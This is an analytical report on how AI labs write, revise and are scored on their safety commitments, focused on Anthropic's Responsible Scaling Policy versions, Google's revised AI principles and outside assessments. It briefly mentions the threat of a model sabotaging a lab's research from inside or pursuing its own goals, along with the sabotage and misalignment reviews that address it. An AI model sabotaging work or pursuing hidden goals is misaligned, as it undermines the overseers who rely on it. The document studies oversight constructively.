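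Anthropic has continued to make decisions that its thresholds don't require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November the company paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the accompanying delay in training did not follow a security incident or a credible fear of one. A company that pauses voluntarily deserves credit. It should then turn the decision into a rule by writing down what made it pause and what would let it resume, so that the next chief executive has more to go on than a general permission to be careful.

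### The people who want to release also judge the tests

In all three frameworks, the company that would profit from a release also decides whether the model is safe enough. Staff who raise doubts may delay a product that their colleagues have worked on for months, and the executives who read their report are responsible for revenue as well as safety. This can distort the result even if nobody lies, because people may ask for another test when an ambiguous result is inconvenient but stop testing when it suits them.

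Labs can set aside thresholds in the same way. Zvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a lab will reword the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to be cautious about an obviously dangerous model that the rules fail to catch, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. He therefore takes the documents seriously but no longer literally. He may be right about how labs behave, but that behavior is a poor basis for trust because readers can hold a lab only to what it wrote.

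There is some evidence that outsiders would read the same results differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on expected progress rather than its current models. The threshold's definition is so hard to apply that reasonable people could have disagreed about the July models. It still matters that, under the policy, Anthropic settles such disagreements.

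Labs reply that their own staff know the models best, and this is largely true. An outsider with a week's access can't know a model as well as the team that watched it throughout training, and a lab has to make many decisions before anyone outside could review them. Labs can also point to Mythos Preview, which was restricted by the people who had a commercial reason to release it. But we can't tell from a few cautious public decisions how the less visible ones went. GovAI says risk reports are valuable for transparency but still largely depend on self-reporting.

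Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It argues in its policy that third parties should eventually decide, probably through regulation, which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an interim plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Amodei wants legislation to require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators.

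The terms of METR's reviews have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the August report, was based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. For the November review, METR had far more access and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. Evaluators with this much access make it harder for a lab to misrepresent a result, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still approve a release that an evaluator thinks is unsafe.

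Anthropic's August report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, one of the company's own models. Zvi notes that the review raised one of his own concerns, that knowing what the company will measure may distort the results. Claude is a strange choice of independent judge when the question is whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, although a model can be good at finding gaps in an argument.

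A lab could reduce the problem without giving anyone a veto. Before testing a model, it could send an outside evaluator a dated list of the tests it planned to run. For each test, the list would state what result would make the lab hold the model back or add safeguards. The lab could change the list later if it recorded each change and the reason for it, and it could publish the whole record with the system card. Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed so often. Making a new list for each model would avoid most of that difficulty. Readers could also see whether the people who wanted the release had changed the standard after seeing the results.

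## How to change published principles

Labs sometimes have to change their principles because the models keep changing. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported finishing the latest round three days late because staff had used the time to get better results from the models. The company decided that the short interval was making teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and extended it to six months. It had also promised a safety margin wide enough for a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence. Keeping these rules would have taken staff time without making anyone much safer.

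A critic could say that Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled it. Anthropic disclosed the delay and gave a good reason, but a promise is only as firm as the rule for changing it, because a lab that can rewrite any rule it finds inconvenient never has to break one. Rewriting a promise also usually does a lab less harm than breaking it, since outsiders have no breach to point to.

### Ways to change a text openly

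A lab can use six tools to show readers that it is changing its principles for good reasons:

- Notice in advance gives outsiders time to object before the new text applies.
- A redline, which is a copy that marks every change from the version before, stops a lab from hiding a deletion among small edits.
- Stated reasons let readers check whether the explanation fits the change.
- Archived versions let anyone compare the texts years later.
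- Board approval means that the executives who want a release can't change the rules for it alone.
- A ban on loosening a rule just before a release that needs it removes the strongest temptation.

| Tool | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI | Google's AI principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in advance | Publishes on or before the day a version takes effect | Announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework | None for the 2025 revision |
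| Redline | For versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 | A post summarised the changes in the 2025 framework | None for the 2025 revision |
| Stated reasons | A changelog, plus a long post for version 3.0 | Promised in its 2026 principles | A general post |
| Archived versions | All, on one page | The 2018 Charter is still online | The 2018 announcement is still online |
| Board approval | Required, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not promised in the 2026 principles | Not promised |
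| No loosening before a release | Not promised | Not promised in the 2026 principles | Not promised |

Anthropic has the best system of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to record the differences between versions in a changelog. Anthropic also archives goals from its safety roadmap, with their original wording and target dates, when it completes or significantly modifies them.

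Anthropic can still publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives nobody time to object. It also lists redlines for the four small revisions of 2026, but its archive has none for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but the company could have published a table showing what happened to each old commitment. California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but it doesn't require such a table.

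### Google removes its list of refusals

Google's AI principles used to rule out the four kinds of application described earlier, including weapons and some surveillance. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version that has no such list.

Some of the old wording survived in a weaker role. Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2018 those principles ruled out certain technologies, but now they are a goal of Google's oversight. If Google had signed a contract in 2024 to build a missile's targeting system, anyone could have said it had broken its own principles. Under the new text, Google could answer that it had overseen the work properly and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

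James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision in a post that day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. So they argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They didn't mention that Google was dropping its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Google added a note to its 2018 announcement saying it had updated the principles. Journalists compared the two versions and reported what was missing.

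Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its own red lines, and argued the episode showed why voluntary principles can't replace law. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the change at a staff meeting that CNBC reported on. He said strict prohibitions didn't fit the more nuanced conversations the company was now having, and that Google would still require benefits to substantially outweigh risks.

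Google's reason supports a much smaller change than it made. If democracies need help with defence, Google could have allowed weapons work for democratic governments under stated conditions, such as a human decision before any strike. It had already allowed cybersecurity and other military work in 2018. Helping democracies is also little reason to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms. Google was entitled to change its mind, and it had written in 2018 that it was willing to adapt, but it should have named the pledges it was withdrawing and given a reason for each.

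### Version 2.2: a footnote changed before a launch

In May 2025, Anthropic made a much smaller change to its ASL-3 security standard, but the timing was worse because Claude Opus 4 would have to meet that standard eight days later. A footnote listed the thieves that the standard did not require Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set a standard for protecting model weights from theft. A footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer has to protect the weights from a skilled engineer who wants to sell them, which a reader of Version 2.1 could have expected.

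Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to put an unguarded model in many people's hands. For automated research, it feared that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the old policy because its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and says that openly dropping a commitment is much better than silently changing the policy right before a release. He doesn't name version 2.2, but it fits, although "silently" would be a little unfair because Anthropic published the version with an explanation in the changelog. The better complaint is that the explanation contained no new facts. Anthropic had already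 reviewed which attackers the standard covered in October 2024, and had issued version 2.1 only six weeks before version 2.2. It could have made the same argument about jailbreaks and theft on either occasion.

Anthropic's answer is the argument itself, which may well be right. The change also didn't mean the company stopped guarding against its own staff. In October 2024 it had planned an insider threat programme and a rule that nobody could access model weights without someone else's approval. But if the old footnote would have delayed Opus 4, the company had a strong reason that week to find the argument convincing.

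A lab can avoid this suspicion by holding each model to the text that was in force when its final tests began, unless the newer text is stricter. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have changed the footnote in May, but the change would have first applied to the next model. If Opus 4 couldn't meet the old standard, the company would have had to admit it or delay the launch.

### Version 3.0: Anthropic drops the promise to pause

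On the first page of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised the public that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

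The pause got most of the attention, but GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, lists several other changes.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind | It delays if it has a clear lead, or to match careful competitors |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Protection required at a future level | Protection recommended to the industry |
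| Automated research | One threshold at an entry-level researcher's job, a second at dramatic acceleration | A single threshold, at dramatic acceleration |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Hacking | Under "active assessment" | Removed |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of goals |

Two of the less noticed changes came at awkward times. Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed the lower research threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It removed that threshold two weeks after deciding, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. To its credit, it had already written a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which was part of the work the threshold would have required. Anthropic also removed hacking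 from the policy without giving a reason, six weeks before it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release.

#### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem described earlier. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it had expected to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, and to use its evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too.

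That plan needed clear evidence, which the tests didn't provide. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic might also have later needed protections that no single company could provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

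Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. That was the right decision, and it deserves more credit than it got, since few readers would have noticed that the definitions were loose.

The competition argument is weaker than it looks, because the old policy already had an exception for it. Under version 2, if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors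 are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic can now go ahead in cases where the old text would have made it keep its safeguards.

#### Williams and Freund: better honest than strict

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and came to a more positive view. They see three things that Anthropic could have done:

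- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that each new model added little risk.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause. This fits what happened in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold and didn't have to stop anything. Under the old policy, it might have been much slower to make that announcement. An obvious objection is that Anthropic admitted this easily because the admission had so few consequences.

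Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a convincing signal of danger, and a risk report that admits high risk but justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. They also think that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. They suggest promises it could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. These are good suggestions because they would slow Anthropic down very little.

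#### Mowshowitz: honest, but at a price

Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before the company needed it. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he writes. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. But he thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that being right to break a promise doesn't excuse anyone from the consequences.

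His evidence is mostly what Anthropic's staff told people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had scolded a critic who doubted that the policy set clear conditions for a pause, and quoted its text: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. So Anthropic got recruits and goodwill from a promise it now describes as always open to revision.

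Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes some of this in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. In replies that Mowshowitz quotes, Drake Thomas, another employee, says that he and others showed poor judgement in how they talked about the policy in 2023 and 2024, and that this merits criticism. He still thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, because specifying the right thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, says that the company misjudged how politics would develop, but that the new transparency commitments have some force.

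Mowshowitz isn't persuaded by Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the policy as a set of hard commitments. He argues that the anger that follows a broken commitment was what enforced it. He is right, because nobody could have taken Anthropic to court over the policy, so the company had little to lose except its reputation. He now wants Anthropic to write "intending" instead of "committed". That goes a bit too far, because a promise still binds a lab until the lab amends it. For example, if Anthropic went a year without publishing a risk report and hadn't changed the policy first, it would have broken its word.

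The argument continued in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Dario Amodei's reply, in which he defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biology filters and the delay to Mythos. His list is a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic never gives anything up. It doesn't answer the complaint about promises, because a company can make many costly decisions without binding itself to make more.

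Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, the closest it has come to such a pause. The delay is short and the shares rose, so it probably doesn't meet his test yet, but it might if Anthropic extends it well beyond January. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

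### Could Anthropic have seen it coming?

When a lab withdraws a promise, readers can ask whether the lab could have included its reason as an exception in the original promise. If so, the lab probably benefited for years from a promise that looked firmer than it was.

Competition fails this test. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the collective action problem in 2019, four years before the first policy, and Askell had since joined Anthropic. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

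According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the 2024 version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore stated the condition well before 2026, but in a footnote. A condition that can cancel the main promise belongs in the same sentence as the promise.

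Anthropic's other reasons for rewriting the policy are stronger than competition, though the company emphasizes competition most. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect clearer test results than the company eventually got, and the change in American politics was hard to predict.

The timing is a separate problem, because outsiders were relying on the commitment to pause for more than a year while staff discussed replacing it. Thomas remembers early discussion of something like version 3.0, widely accessible to staff, in January 2025. Anthropic then published version 2.1 in March and version 2.2 in May, and both open with the old commitment. The early discussion wasn't a decision, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently" before it came out. But Anthropic could have added a sentence to version 2.1 to say that it was reviewing the commitment.

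### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit; changes how it uses internal feedback on risk reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust |
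| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refines the rules on analysing single models between risk reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the research threshold again; changes who sees risk reports, what period they cover, how Anthropic discloses cuts and how reviewers divide the work |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy shows why it is useful to read more than a lab's summary of its changes. On its updates page, Anthropic described two clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it listed three revisions and conceded that the new research threshold involved "some substantive changes". Readers of version 3.0 could have thought that AI would cross the threshold by doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 requires a doubling of overall progress, which is harder to reach because twice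 as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

Anthropic introduced a research threshold in October 2024 and has redefined it four times since, in versions 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold that changes this often can't give outsiders much warning, even if each revision was an honest attempt to say what the company meant.

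Amodei's November essay describes several voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken since version 3.4, and he hopes to formalise them over time. They include the 14-day wait described earlier. Because the wait isn't in the policy, Anthropic can drop it without a board vote or a changelog entry.

### How to classify a change

Labs tend to call changes to their principles updates or clarifications, whether the changes tighten the principles or loosen them. A reader can tell which by comparing what the old and new texts allow.

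1. Use the redline to find every sentence that changed, including definitions and footnotes. Version 2.2 changed only a footnote.
2. Look for something the lab could do under the new text that would have broken the old one. If there is anything, the change is a loosening.
3. Look for something the lab could do under the old text that would break the new one. If there is anything, the change is a tightening. A sentence can do both, and then it counts as two changes.
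4. If neither search finds anything, the change is a clarification. If the old sentence had two reasonable readings and the new one keeps only the easier, call it a clarification in the lab's favour. Anyone who relied on the stricter reading has lost something.
5. Check what the lab was about to do. A loosening matters more if a model then in testing might have failed the old rule.

The redline from version 3.3 to version 3.4 is a good one to practice on, because Anthropic groups its edits, except for small typo and formatting fixes, into five changes and explains each.

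| Change in version 3.4 | What the lab can now do, or no longer do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI hasn't crossed the research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI | Treat the threshold as unmet in a case where a reader might have thought AI had crossed it | Clarification in the lab's favour |
| At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Keep some passages from most of its staff | Loosening |
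| A risk report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication | Leave out a model it released in the last month | Loosening |
| Anthropic must disclose when it cuts something from the public report | No longer make a cut without disclosing it | Tightening |
| Several external reviewers may each read different sections | Complete a review in which no single outsider reads the whole report | Clarification in the lab's favour |

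Only one of the five changes makes the policy stricter, and Anthropic was already doing what that change requires. Most of the others have sensible reasons. A fast-growing company has good reason to keep its most sensitive details from thousands of people, and a report with a fixed cut-off date can be more thorough. Dividing the external review is riskier, because a reviewer may need to compare two sections to notice a weakness in an argument.

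Version 3.4, which made the research threshold harder to meet, took effect only a week before the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed it. If Anthropic had agreed with METR, its rules on external review and its promises about competitors could have applied. Anthropic still had a good reason for the change. It wants the threshold to catch progress that feeds on itself, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate. According to Zinner's account of the November filing, the company declared the threshold met four months after the change, which also counts in its favour.

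## How outsiders check and score a lab

A redline shows how a lab has changed its promises. To find out whether the lab kept them, an outsider has to compare the text with what the lab did, and can do much of this with public documents and a spreadsheet. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made this comparison for sixteen companies that had made the same eight commitments to the US government, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Their study is a good model, and because they published their data, readers can also learn from its mistakes.

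### The procedure in seven steps

1. Save a dated copy of every document that contains a promise, preferably in a public web archive so that other people can confirm the date. Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep. Someone who starts saving copies after a dispute begins may find only the new text.
2. Extract every commitment word for word, with its conditions and the models it covers. A paraphrase can easily turn "work toward" into "will". In July 2023 the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than any on the market, which a company behind the frontier could hardly break. Two months later it covered models more powerful than each company's own best.
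3. Turn each commitment into indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded questions, and write down what evidence would earn each point. Wang and colleagues made 30 yes-or-no indicators from the eight commitments. For "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to name such a team and show that it had enough resources or authority. Vague promises cause the most trouble at this step, because the assessor ends up deciding what the company promised. Wang and colleagues also refined their criteria while scoring, so what they had learned about the companies may have influenced the standard.
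4. Gather public evidence from fixed kinds of source, up to a fixed date. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and journalism. They searched by hand, then ran a standard query for each company and indicator through an AI search tool and read the pages it found. If an assessor misses a document, a kept promise looks like a failure.
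5. Have two people score everything separately and record a source and a quotation for each score. In this study, the two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or about 76%. Two people who awarded points at random half the time would agree on about 240, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The four authors then discussed the other 117 and settled each one. It helps to mark such scores in the final table, because readers can't otherwise tell which ones were close.
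6. Send the lab its draft scores and ask for corrections. Fix errors of fact, and keep a public record of what changed. Some labs won't answer, and those that do may gain an advantage that has little to do with safety. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey before it grades them, and counts answering the survey as one of its 37 indicators.
7. Publish every score with its evidence and the reason for it. Readers can then find mistakes that the assessors missed. In their text, for example, Wang and colleagues give Microsoft 83%, but their table of individual judgements awards it only 22 of 30 points, which is 73%.

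### How sixteen companies did

The companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 39%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first companies to sign did better than later ones partly because the commitments suited their business.

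Two indicators were met by all sixteen companies. One was for reporting what a model can do, which companies do anyway to sell it. The other was for joining a forum on safety standards, which every company met by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the one for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the institute access to their models.

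The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each got two points out of three. This result is worrying, but it measures only what companies had published about their security, so a company with excellent security that never discussed it would also have scored zero.

The 17% also depends on how the study treats Palantir, which sells data analysis software. Wang and colleagues list Palantir in their text among the eleven companies that scored zero, but in their table they give it all three points by default because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models. Those three points raise the average from 17% to 23%.

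Points given by default raise other scores too. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-made images and sound, but many got those points because they didn't make models that produce images or sound. Palantir got half of its 14 points for promises that didn't apply to it. It would be better to leave indicators that don't apply to a company out of its score. Palantir would then have 7 points out of 23, or 30%, instead of 14 out of 30, or 47%.

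Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even if a company did something else that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They defend this as a minimum standard they could apply consistently to a vague promise. That is reasonable, but a high score then shows that a company did something under each heading, and very little about whether it did enough.

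### OpenAI's 25 points

OpenAI's score is easy to follow because Wang and colleagues give a reason for every point.

| Commitment | Points | What earned or lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 of 3 | Internal tests, a network of outside specialists, and a system card for the o1 model that covered every risk in the pledge |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum; access for the US AI Safety Institute |
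| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Secure research environments and access controls; no evidence of an insider threat programme |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 of 2 | A bug bounty programme that includes problems with models |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Watermarks, a detection tool for its own images, and work on a shared standard |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | No full description of o1's limitations; a list of prohibited uses but none of appropriate ones |
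| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Nothing about an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | A cancer care project and courses for teachers; a fund for AI literacy that was too narrow |

OpenAI's total is 25 of 30, or 83.3%, though another scorer could fairly reach a different total. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, which is a procedure rather than research. It got the point for helping with society's greatest challenges because it works with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Amazon didn't get that second point because its services for drug developers were commercial, and it's hard to tell from the published reasons why the two cases differ. A scorer who withheld both points from OpenAI would give it 23, or 77%.

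A more lenient scorer might give OpenAI a higher score. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund to improve voters' and vulnerable communities' understanding of AI. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. The o1 system card also described many safety problems, which a lenient scorer might accept as a report on limitations. Credit for both would bring OpenAI's score to 27, or 90%. A fair range for OpenAI is therefore roughly 77% to 90%, and small differences between companies near the top mean little.

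OpenAI lost each of the five points because the scorers found no evidence or too little, which doesn't show that it broke a promise. Anthropic earned the point for insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme to address them, so OpenAI might have earned the point by publishing one sentence. Five months after the cut-off date, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. A yes-or-no indicator of whether a programme exists wouldn't have captured that change.

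### Grading the promises themselves

Wang and colleagues examined whether companies had acted on the White House commitments, without judging the commitments themselves. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed the quality of companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it published in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks, and Anthropic came first with 34%.

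SaferAI divided its 65 criteria among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it will accept for each type of risk. The company could express this limit as a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, and as an amount of economic damage for hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept.

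Each criterion has seven levels from 0% to 100%, so a framework can get partial credit. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and a second scored governance, then two more reviewed everything. The researchers published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements. These notes are more useful to a drafter than a grade, because they show which sentence to change.

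OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could roughly triple the median score using only existing practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and copying the best practices would score 75%. Most frameworks don't mention a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

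The most important finding for checking promises is that many are too vague. SaferAI concluded that outsiders can't easily use such commitments to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it kept its word. Vagueness lowered a company's score in SaferAI's study but could raise it in Wang and colleagues' study, because a company can satisfy a promise to "protect children" with almost any helpful step.

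SaferAI's standard comes largely from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, and anyone who suspects favouritism can compare the published quotations. But companies might reasonably wonder whether hiring SaferAI as an adviser is the surest way to get a better score.

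The scores are also getting old. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still included the promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The 34% is therefore not a score for Anthropic's present policy.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers much more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies in six areas, including results on safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Five companies answered its survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

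| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C+ is worth 2.3. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. That is far too small to mean anything, particularly since the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take seriously. As of early December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the July edition as its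 latest.

The reviewers were harshest about the weakened promises to pause, writing that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0, and that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also asked several companies to replace words with measurable thresholds, which SaferAI had also called for.

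The reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the best grade in that area, a few months after the company dropped its main promise. This could happen because the index compares each company with a fixed standard, and Anthropic's policy was still more detailed than its competitors' policies. A redline comparing the old and new versions of a policy is more useful than the grade for judging whether a lab has become more or less bound by its word.

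The grades are harder to trace than the scores in the other two studies. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, but keeps their individual grades confidential, and the reviewers didn't have to explain each one. Someone at Google DeepMind who disagreed with the company's C- for governance could dispute the evidence but couldn't find out which fact had lowered the grade most.

### Why OpenAI got both 83% and 33%

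The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI became much worse within a year or that one of the studies was wrong.

| | Wang and colleagues | SaferAI's study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the company published evidence of doing what it promised? | How does the promise compare with good risk management? | How responsibly does the company behave overall? |
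| Evidence | The company's own publications up to the end of 2024 | The framework alone | Public material, test results, news reports and a survey, up to June 2026 |
| Scale | Yes or no | 0% to 100%, in seven levels | Letter grades |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

The company scores for Wang and colleagues come from their table of individual judgements.

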